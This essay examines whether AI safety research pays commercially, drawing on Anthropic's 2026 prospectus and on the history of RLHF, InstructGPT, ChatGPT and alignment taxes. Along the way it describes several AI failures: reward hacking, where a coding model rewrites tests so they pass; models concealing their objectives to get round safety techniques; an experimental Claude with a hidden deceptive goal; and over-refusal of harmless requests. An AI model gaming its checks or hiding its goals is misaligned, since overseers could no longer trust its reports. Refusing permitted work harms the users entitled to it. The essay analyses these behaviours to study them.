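# Alignment as a commercial asset: whether safety research creates market value for AI developers

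## The claim that safety pays, and what would count as evidence

Safety research aims to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI developers fund some of it themselves, and people disagree about what the developers get in return. Some executives say the research improves their products and makes their companies more valuable. Critics reply that customers pay for what a system can do and for whatever part of its safety they notice. The sales figures each side cites are usually consistent with both views.

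Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, expressed something of both views in its prospectus, the disclosure that American law required before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Reuters reporters Wang and Soni described a version that the agency had reviewed. In it, Anthropic called building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and added that "the market will reward it". They reported that the company also described the returns on its safety investments as unclear and the work as "resource-intensive", and did not disclose its spending on safety research. It attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to the release of new models.

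Neither statement is strong evidence. The company stated its belief about the market when it had shares to sell, and it went on to sell a record $81.3 billion of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The line about unclear returns comes from a document that also helps protect the company legally. Companies going public have to disclose what might go wrong, and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in the public version. A careful lawyer would probably have called the returns unclear whatever the executives thought.

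### Where alignment and capability meet and part

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Journalists often leave out that last condition. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes alignment as ensuring that systems do what humans ask of them. The condition matters commercially because a system that behaves well only under observation would pass a customer's trial and fail afterwards. Safety research includes alignment as well as safeguards against misuse, testing, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever their purpose.

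A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. If a customer pastes in a contract and asks for a three-sentence summary, the base model may be able to write one, but it may instead add another clause to the contract because it was trained to continue text. A model further trained to follow instructions writes the summary, so the customer gets what they intended and the product is more useful. In this case, alignment and capability improve together for the buyer, who is not billed for them separately.

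A programmer might ask a coding model to repair some software until every test passes, only for the model to rewrite the tests instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was for. It takes skill, and a weaker model might never have found the shortcut. This model is capable but poorly aligned, and a programmer who reads only the test report would think it had repaired the software.

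Cheating of this sort may also get harder to spot as models improve. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a developer struggles to measure its models' alignment, customers can hardly use alignment to decide which model to buy.

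Some safety research has no customer. At a meeting Vox sat in on, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of Claude with a public goal of answering helpfully and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer in comparisons, would remove the deception. Nobody would buy that model, so any money the experiment earns Anthropic would have to come from changes to how the company trains the models it does sell.

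### Three claims and two objections

"Safety pays" can mean at least three things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it supported the others.

One version of the claim that safety pays is that alignment techniques make the product work better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, alignment work can attract buyers who don't care about safety or know who made the model, as long as they prefer models that follow instructions. Writers on the subject call such an investment an alignment windfall when a company expects it both to help align advanced AI and to raise profits within about a year. The reverse is an alignment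 tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one.

The reputation claim concerns what customers believe about the developer. Ortutay reported that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its safety-mindedness. In *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, Eadicicco and Goldman (2026) offered Apple as a parallel. Apple was heavily criticised for refusing to help investigators unlock the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino attack, but privacy later became part of its brand. The parallel makes the claim plausible for AI but doesn't establish it, and Eadicicco and Goldman also thought Anthropic's guardrails might now be obstacles to its success. A developer's reputation for safety can also improve while its model stays the same, and can survive after the developer weakens the policies behind it.

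Another claim is that safety work avoids losses. Anthropic warned of many such losses in its filing. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, it warned that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" after a safety incident. The return on this kind of safety work is the accidents it prevents, which do not appear in the accounts.

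A safety failure at one AI developer can also hurt the others. Ortutay quoted Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even a rival's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation down on its own business. A developer's caution therefore helps protect its competitors but cannot fully protect the developer itself. A company also can't lose more than everything it has. Any harm beyond that is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the sale and isn't included in the price. Anthropic conceded, in Nolan's account, that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

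A single safeguard can support one of these claims and count against another. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons does not make the product better for an accountant and may occasionally interfere with their work, but it could prevent a ruinous lawsuit. Better instruction-following makes the product more useful to the accountant but does not stop someone from using it to build a weapon. Each of the three claims here comes from Anthropic or its chief executive, and the company gains if customers or investors believe any of them.

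One objection to this claim is that safety and capability are distinct properties, so a market that pays for capability does not generally reward safety. The distinction goes back at least to Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team. Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* recounts that in 2018 he introduced the term "intent alignment" for an AI that is trying to do what a given person wants of it. A system can try to do this and fail, or succeed at something nobody wanted. Christiano's definition does not extend to markets, but a natural inference is that buyers who pay for results will pay for alignment only where it produces results they can see. Anthropic's remark that new models drive its revenue fits this well.

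Anthropic replies that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, in The Straits Times, described this position as a paradox, since the company also says that greater capability creates more room for misuse and loss of control. The reply has some merit, because researchers cannot study the dangers of advanced models without having such models, but it is also the argument one would expect from a company that sells them. Even if safety work depends on capability work, alignment and capability remain different properties. The coding model that rewrites its tests is still more capable, and it is still less aligned than its owner would like.

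Jessica Dai, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley when she wrote her essay, accepts the product claim almost entirely but objects to what it implies. She wrote that RLHF and its successors are "almost exactly tailored to build better products", and argued that financial pressure turns alignment work into "product development in disguise", which yields a chatbot that sounds good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One described a Mei Ling and the other a Mei Chen, both shy, studious and diligent, although developers had trained both systems to avoid offensive language. One prompt put to two early chatbots is weak evidence about anything inside them, and it has no bearing on catastrophe. It does show how a model can meet a standard that customers would notice while failing one they would not.

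On Dai's view, then, some safety work does sell, and the problem is the work that doesn't. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, applied a similar idea to the stock market. He complained that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors, and he called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. His objection could hold even if spending on RLHF returned tenfold.

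### Four kinds of evidence, and why sales prove little

Researchers can look at what buyers say, what they buy, how prices move, and what happens after a shock.

Statements are the weakest of the four. A manager loses nothing by telling a survey that safety matters, and a seller's account of what customers want, such as Amodei's, is even weaker evidence. Developers' spending might be better evidence if companies funded safety research only when they expected a return, but Anthropic is a poor test of that assumption because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Such a company may knowingly fund safety at a loss. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi read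 the filing as playing down that willingness, which would be understandable in a document addressed to investors.

Purchases cost the buyer something, which makes them better evidence. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, a figure from the prospectus that appears in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It is tempting to read this as a market verdict on the company best known for safety. But suppose that one firm's sales lead over a rival is roughly

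S = aC + bF

where C is its lead in capability, F its lead in safety as customers perceive it, and a and b are what the market pays for each. A single comparison gives S. It cannot give a and b separately, and if b were zero the safer firm would still outsell its rival so long as it was also the more capable one. This is the confounding problem. Adding more firms to the comparison helps only if some of them are safe and weak, or strong and careless.

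There are three reasons to expect C and F to move together. Revenue from capable models pays for safety research. The same people also work on both capabilities and safety. On the day Anthropic's shares listed, Amodei said that the people behind its most capable systems would have to turn even more towards checking that those systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Finally, a company that believes safety requires power will try to have both.

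How customers come to a product helps a little in distinguishing these explanations. The New Republic quoted a passage in which Anthropic wrote that people who "experience Claude's value firsthand" go on to press for it at work. These buyers seem to be responding to the product in use, which fits the product claim and the capability explanation about equally. It fits the reputation claim less well, though a good reputation might still matter later, when a legal department has to approve the contract.

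Changes over time can also help. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026. thezvi considered this a slowdown and attributed it mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to those of OpenAI and others. If that is correct, a is large. But this explanation rests on users' impressions, and the same post mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

Share prices respond to news within minutes, but they respond to all of it. An event study tries to isolate one item by measuring how far a share moved beyond the market's own movement. In its usual form the abnormal return is

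AR = R − (α + βM)

where R is the share's return over the period, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market, as estimated from earlier trading. Anthropic's first day shows why the correction matters. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. They had opened at $111.50, so anyone who bought at the opening was down about 13% by the close.

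Amodei also promised that day that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment and would not bend to business pressure, the Hindustan Times reported. Nobody can tell from the share price what investors thought of the promise, because a newly listed share has no earlier trading from which to estimate α and β, and a first-day gain partly reflects how low the company and its banks set the offer price. Prices also can't capture the risk that Anthropic kills everyone, since, as thezvi noted, its stock and bonds would perform identically in that case.

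A sudden change in a developer's reputation offers the best chance of separating the effect of reputation on sales from the effect of capability, because a model's capability does not change overnight. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the use of its models or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Anthropic refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In principle, one could compare private customers' purchases before and after these events.

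Even this shock does not isolate the effect of safety on sales. Eadicicco and Goldman noted that Anthropic also loosened its core safety policy in the week of the ultimatum, so a customer following the news would have seen the company hold firm on safety and give ground on it within days. The designation also gave customers a reason to stay away that was unrelated to how much they valued safety. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A fall in sales after February might therefore reflect fear of the government, and a rise might reflect admiration for the refusal, publicity or the release of a better model.

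## How human feedback turned a text predictor into a product

People who say that safety research pays usually point to RLHF. Researchers worried about misaligned AI developed the method, OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and ChatGPT reached the public faster than almost any internet service before it. But it is hard to tell how much RLHF contributed to that success, because by then OpenAI also had a stronger base model and many example answers written by people, and it offered ChatGPT for free on a website.

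### A method from safety research

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. It works well when somebody can write down how to compute the score, as in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks where nobody can, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. A programmer could write a rough scoring rule based on the robot's sensors, but that would invite reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the programmer intended. The paper, written by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, linked this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

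Researchers had contractors watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and choose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the system being trained used those predictions as its reward. Between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time was enough for most of the standard tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a scoring rule.

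Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work. They cited experiments with human feedback going back to 2009 and claimed credit for making the idea work on much more complex behaviour. That history matters for the later argument about whether somebody else would have built RLHF anyway.

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. Their smaller model had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network and a rough measure of its size. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from the feedback models writing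 longer summaries. In the larger models, length explained about a third of their advantage over imitation.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misalignment partly motivated their work. An invented fact in a summary is easy to catch, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They were also improving something that people would pay for. The safety work and the product work are hard to separate at any point in this history.

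### The training, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model.

The training began with demonstrations, in which contractors wrote responses to prompts such as a request for a story about a wise frog. The team collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to predict them word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 had learned from web pages in the same way, so only the text changed at this stage. Afterwards, the model usually attempted the task in a prompt.

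Stiennon and colleagues had already described a weakness in training a model to imitate demonstrations. The training penalises the model for departing from the demonstration but does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. A person comparing two finished answers can easily tell which error matters.

So the contractors next ranked answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine responses and put them in order. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team used the pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. For each pair the training minimises

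loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the two scores into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.5 and another 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers that answer and 1.31 if the labeller prefers the other. With a gap of 3, the prediction rises to 95% and the loss for being wrong rises to 3.05. Training therefore pushes scores apart when labellers are consistent and keeps them close together when labellers disagree. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because only the gap matters. The InstructGPT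 team used this freedom to shift the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

Any two labellers chose the same answer only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. The reward model's score, which guides the rest of the training, summarises fairly noisy opinions and reflects whatever the labellers happened to like, including flattery.

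The last stage was the reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers attached, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. What the algorithm maximised was not r alone but

R = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_SFT is the probability that the supervised model gave it at the start. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the supervised model. With β at 0.02, the default in these experiments, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 points of reward, which a real improvement can easily outweigh.

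The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on ordinary answers, and its scores are unreliable for other text. Without the penalty, the language model would eventually find text that scores very well but reads badly, a form of reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues added that the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer. Ouyang and colleagues tried removing the penalty and, separately, setting β to 2, and labellers gave poor ratings in both cases.

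### The InstructGPT results

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, produced the training data and did the main evaluations. They had passed a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they recognised harmful content. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The test prompts came from OpenAI customers whose data the team had kept out of the training set. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

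The labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That share fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given an introductory prompt that had won a contest held by two researchers. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

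The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3 in two obvious ways. InstructGPT had been trained on the preferences of the same people who judged it, and the prompts came from customers who were already using an earlier InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues checked both. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. The remaining weakness is that everyone involved was working for OpenAI, and a contractor's preference for an answer doesn't show that a customer would pay for it.

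Human feedback improved safety much less than usefulness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to produce toxic text InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was no better on two standard tests of bias. These results partly reflect a decision to have labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm during training. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. RLHF in 2022 had aligned the model with what customers wanted, and customers can be expected to pay for that part of alignment.

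Alignment also took little computing compared with the original training. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and GPT-3's original training had taken 3,640. The two alignment stages together therefore used 1.8% as much computing as the base model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. The comparison leaves out what OpenAI paid its contractors and researchers, and it assumes the base model already exists. Even so, this is about as close to an alignment windfall as the published record comes. A developer that can satisfy its users with a model a hundredth of the size also saves money on every answer it serves.

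The method did have a cost, which the authors called an alignment tax. Plain RLHF made the largest model worse on several public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus original training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), % correct | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage), F1 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage), F1 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
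| French to English translation, BLEU | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 and BLEU measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, and higher scores are better. The prompts in these tests included no worked examples.

The right-hand column shows the results when the team mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning and also rewarded the model for predicting it, to preserve its earlier abilities. This did not much affect what the labellers preferred, and it recovered most of the losses on SQuADv2 and translation. It barely helped on DROP, although with a few worked examples in the prompt the DROP score recovered to 33.3, against GPT-3's 35.3. In tests on the smallest model, raising the drift penalty to a hundred times its usual strength did not fix the losses. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the commercial stakes, writing that a technique with a high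 tax might not be adopted.

### From the API to ChatGPT

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which developers build its models into their own software. Versions of InstructGPT had by then been in beta for more than a year. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the work, wrote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking each model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might bring in relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a web page would continue. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back. Leike chose the example himself, but the table above shows that GPT-3 was a capable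 model, though awkward to use.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with small changes in data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. In its launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. It also said that the model was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

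OpenAI offered ChatGPT free, as a research preview. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that it had about 100 million users by January on some estimates, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever. By February Microsoft was building the technology into Office and its search engine Bing under a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Neither number measures what users would have paid for ChatGPT, since they got it free and Microsoft was buying into the whole company and its future models.

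### Whether reinforcement learning was the cause

OpenAI wrote in January 2022 that RLHF "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and that it could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. On this account, alignment mainly made the base model's abilities accessible. That is still valuable, since a company can hardly charge for abilities its customers can't use. But there was also a way to make them accessible without reinforcement learning.

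In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google described a technique they called instruction tuning. They rewrote more than 60 existing language datasets as instructions and used them to train a model with 137 billion parameters. The training was ordinary supervised learning and did not require labellers to compare outputs. Given no worked examples, the resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, including on kinds of task it had not been trained on.

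Ouyang and colleagues tested this rival by training GPT-3 on the FLAN data. Their labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time. Much of that difference probably came from the data rather than the reinforcement learning. The FLAN datasets consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short questions, and those made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers.

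The InstructGPT team's own supervised model, fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations, is a fairer comparison. Labellers preferred the finished InstructGPT to this model 73% of the time. By the formula above, that is a reward gap of about 1.0, while the 85% preference over GPT-3 is a gap of about 1.7. If one scale fits all three models, about 0.7 of that 1.7 came from the demonstrations and about 1.0 from reinforcement learning. This estimate is rough, and the reinforcement learning stage also drew on many more human judgements. Still, it suggests that reinforcement learning made a real difference in OpenAI's tests, and that a developer without it would have had a fair part of the gain.

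OpenAI noted in January 2022 that the models customers used through its API had a "similar but slightly different training method" from the published one. According to Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the later text-davinci-002 learned by imitating human demonstrations and its own high-scoring answers, while text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, was a "true" RLHF model. So at least one instruction-following model that OpenAI sold in 2022 was trained with human feedback but without reinforcement learning. Scale had supplied labellers for InstructGPT and had an interest in presenting RLHF as an advance. Christiano judged the improvement from 002 to 003 real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models, so comparing them does not reliably isolate the effect of reinforcement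 learning.

Comparisons of typical answers may miss what mattered for a public launch, because a company that opens a chatbot to everyone has to worry about its worst answers. Some of Christiano's critics argued that RLHF was most useful for preventing those. Their example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for hostile replies. The critics believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behaviour as a sign that a product without RLHF was not viable. Christiano answered that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002, also trained without reinforcement learning, did not. Both sides were guessing from outside how Microsoft had trained the system, so the episode is weak evidence for either view.

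The other rival explanation for ChatGPT's success is that the public could use it through a website. Instruction-following models had been the default on OpenAI's API for ten months before ChatGPT appeared, without comparable uptake. Christiano thought ChatGPT differed mainly because it was a conversational assistant anyone could use, while the API was for developers, and because it reached a public that had not noticed how good the models had become. He guessed that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

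The ten months between InstructGPT and ChatGPT are good evidence that RLHF alone does not produce 100 million users, but weaker evidence that it contributed little. The API was never going to reach a mass public, and for much of the InstructGPT project OpenAI had admitted users from a waiting list that it first filled from its employees' contacts. ChatGPT was also trained on new dialogue data. One participant in the argument had tried conversing with text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT clearly better on its release day. This is one person's impression, but the two systems differed in more than the convenience of their interfaces.

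The explanations are also compatible. A free chatbot without feedback training would probably have embarrassed OpenAI into withdrawing it, and the trained model would probably have stayed obscure if it had been available only through a developers' API. If so, the success depended on both the training and the website, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. Human feedback in the broad sense, including the demonstrations, was probably necessary for a chatbot that the public could use, but the evidence that the reinforcement learning itself was necessary is much weaker.

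### Christiano's defence and the replies

By the time ChatGPT launched, some people in AI safety had come to think that research on RLHF did more harm than good by making AI more profitable. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on it between 2017 and 2020, though he did not claim that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

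His case for the research started from his view that the simplest plausible alignment strategies involve humans judging what AI systems do. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to evaluate an action's consequences and because a system might behave well only until it was strong enough not to need to. He wanted researchers to encounter those problems early. He thought much of the earlier alignment work had addressed problems that RLHF already solves while missing the ways it fails.

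Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had cruder fixes for the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that by then companies would have had good reason to develop it themselves. He also thought safety researchers generally contribute a small part of total progress in capability, since there are few of them and they are not trying to speed it up.

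The inventor of RLHF defends his work against the charge of harm by arguing that it made little commercial difference, which is awkward for anyone who cites RLHF as proof that safety pays. If he is right, the best-known example of profitable safety research is weak. If his critics are right, the example is strong but also gives a reason to worry about research of this kind.

One critic, replying to Christiano, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano at first thought the figure was far too high. But the critic was counting total AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

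They still disagreed about what it meant. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed closer to eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems. He also worried that a race between two very large companies would make regulation harder. Both estimates rest on little more than intuition, but even the people arguing most fiercely over whether RLHF had been harmful thought the release had sped up AGI by a few months at most.

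Christiano separated the research from the release of ChatGPT. He thought it was reasonable to call the release a destructive decision by OpenAI, and he took more seriously the complaint that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. But he argued that the world would eventually have discovered how good the models were, probably when GPT-4 came out.

### Whether others would have built it

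Both the commercial and the moral argument depend on what would have happened without the alignment researchers. Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. He thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful things. The critic replied that Schulman was motivated by safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would mainly help to commercialise AI. The critic wanted to see teams working on RLHF that had no connection to Christiano's circle, and he did not count Anthropic because so many of its people had come from OpenAI.

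The Decoder noted that shortly before ChatGPT, DeepMind had introduced Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback. This shows that OpenAI was not alone in late 2022, but it is poor evidence of independent invention because three of the 2017 paper's six authors were at DeepMind. The older experiments with human feedback are stronger evidence, and so is FLAN, whose researchers described their aim as better performance on unseen tasks. People with no particular interest in alignment were already getting models to follow instructions. They would probably have turned to human comparisons once imitation stopped improving their products, though perhaps a year or more later.

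Critics also argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up the race, because they would not have. He rejected both claims, arguing that the main effect of any research is to get something done sooner and in a cleaner form, and that any harm from acceleration has to be weighed against what the research achieved.

If rivals would have had RLHF within a year or two anyway, OpenAI's alignment team created only part of ChatGPT's value. It gave the company a head start, which can be worth a great deal in a market where one product becomes the name for the whole category. That head start is still worth much less than the combined value of all the models that have since used RLHF, most of which belong to other companies.

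### What has joined RLHF since

Developers still use human comparisons in 2026, usually as one part of a longer training process, but models now make some of the comparisons. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of written principles and another model trains on its judgements. This saves money on labellers and spares them from reading large amounts of harmful text.

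Many developers also found a way to skip the reward model. The formula for R above has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r/β). Rearranging this gives the reward gap between two answers in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r_preferred − r_rejected = β log[π(preferred)/π_SFT(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_SFT(rejected)]

In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on ranked pairs of responses. It learns from the same human choices as RLHF but needs no separate scoring network and no trial and error, so developers much smaller than OpenAI can use it.

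The larger change came with the reasoning models that OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released from late 2024 onwards. Much of their training rewards results that a computer can check, such as a correct mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests. This part of the training doesn't use human preferences, and its purpose is plainly to make the models more capable. It also brings back the problem that Christiano and colleagues set out to avoid in 2017, because somebody again has to write the scoring rule, and a coding model can satisfy it by rewriting the tests.

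## What safety training and safeguards cost in performance

RLHF made InstructGPT more useful to OpenAI's customers but worse at some standard tests. Whether safety work pays for itself depends on gains and losses like these, and on several costs that capability tests don't measure.

The total performance lost to safety training and safeguards is called the alignment tax. *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with the idea and Christiano with popularizing it. In a 2020 talk, Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax: persuading developers to accept it and doing research to reduce it. People usually considered a tax of zero the best possible outcome, because then nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

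### The parts of the tax

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes three kinds of tax: the performance a model loses through alignment, the expense of aligning it, and the delay to its release. The expense includes researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. Leike once estimated that RLHF made up 5% to 20% of the total cost of OpenAI's instruction-following GPT-3. That is well above its share of the computing, because the total also includes paying engineers and labellers.

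Once the product is on sale, safeguards that check every request use computing power, which makes the service slower or more expensive to run. They also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests.

A developer pays for safety training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays to check requests for as long as people use the model. Over-refusal mostly affects the minority of users whose legitimate work resembles something dangerous. A developer can also trade one drawback for another, for instance by releasing a model sooner with a crude filter that refuses too many requests.

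### The case for a negative tax

Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, has promoted the opposite idea, the alignment windfall, in which a company expects alignment work to raise its profits within three to 12 months. Its example is its own method of breaking a research task into small steps that a person can inspect. Elicit's users stake their reputations on the answers, so it argues that the same work makes the system trustworthy and makes it sell. This is plausible for such customers, but Elicit also called its own product the best existing example of a windfall while advertising for staff. Its definition depends on what a company expects, so an investment that never earns anything could still qualify.

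AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, goes further and argues that the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a system more capable. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) lists ten papers as evidence. Some fit the claim fairly well, such as one that used human-preference training to reduce factual errors in systems that look up documents. Another describes how to reduce the loss of abilities during RLHF by averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training, which is evidence that the tax was positive to begin with. A third has a model generate, combine and refine its own answers to planning problems, and it is hard to see why that counts as alignment research. AE Studio was also asking government and industry to fund work like its own.

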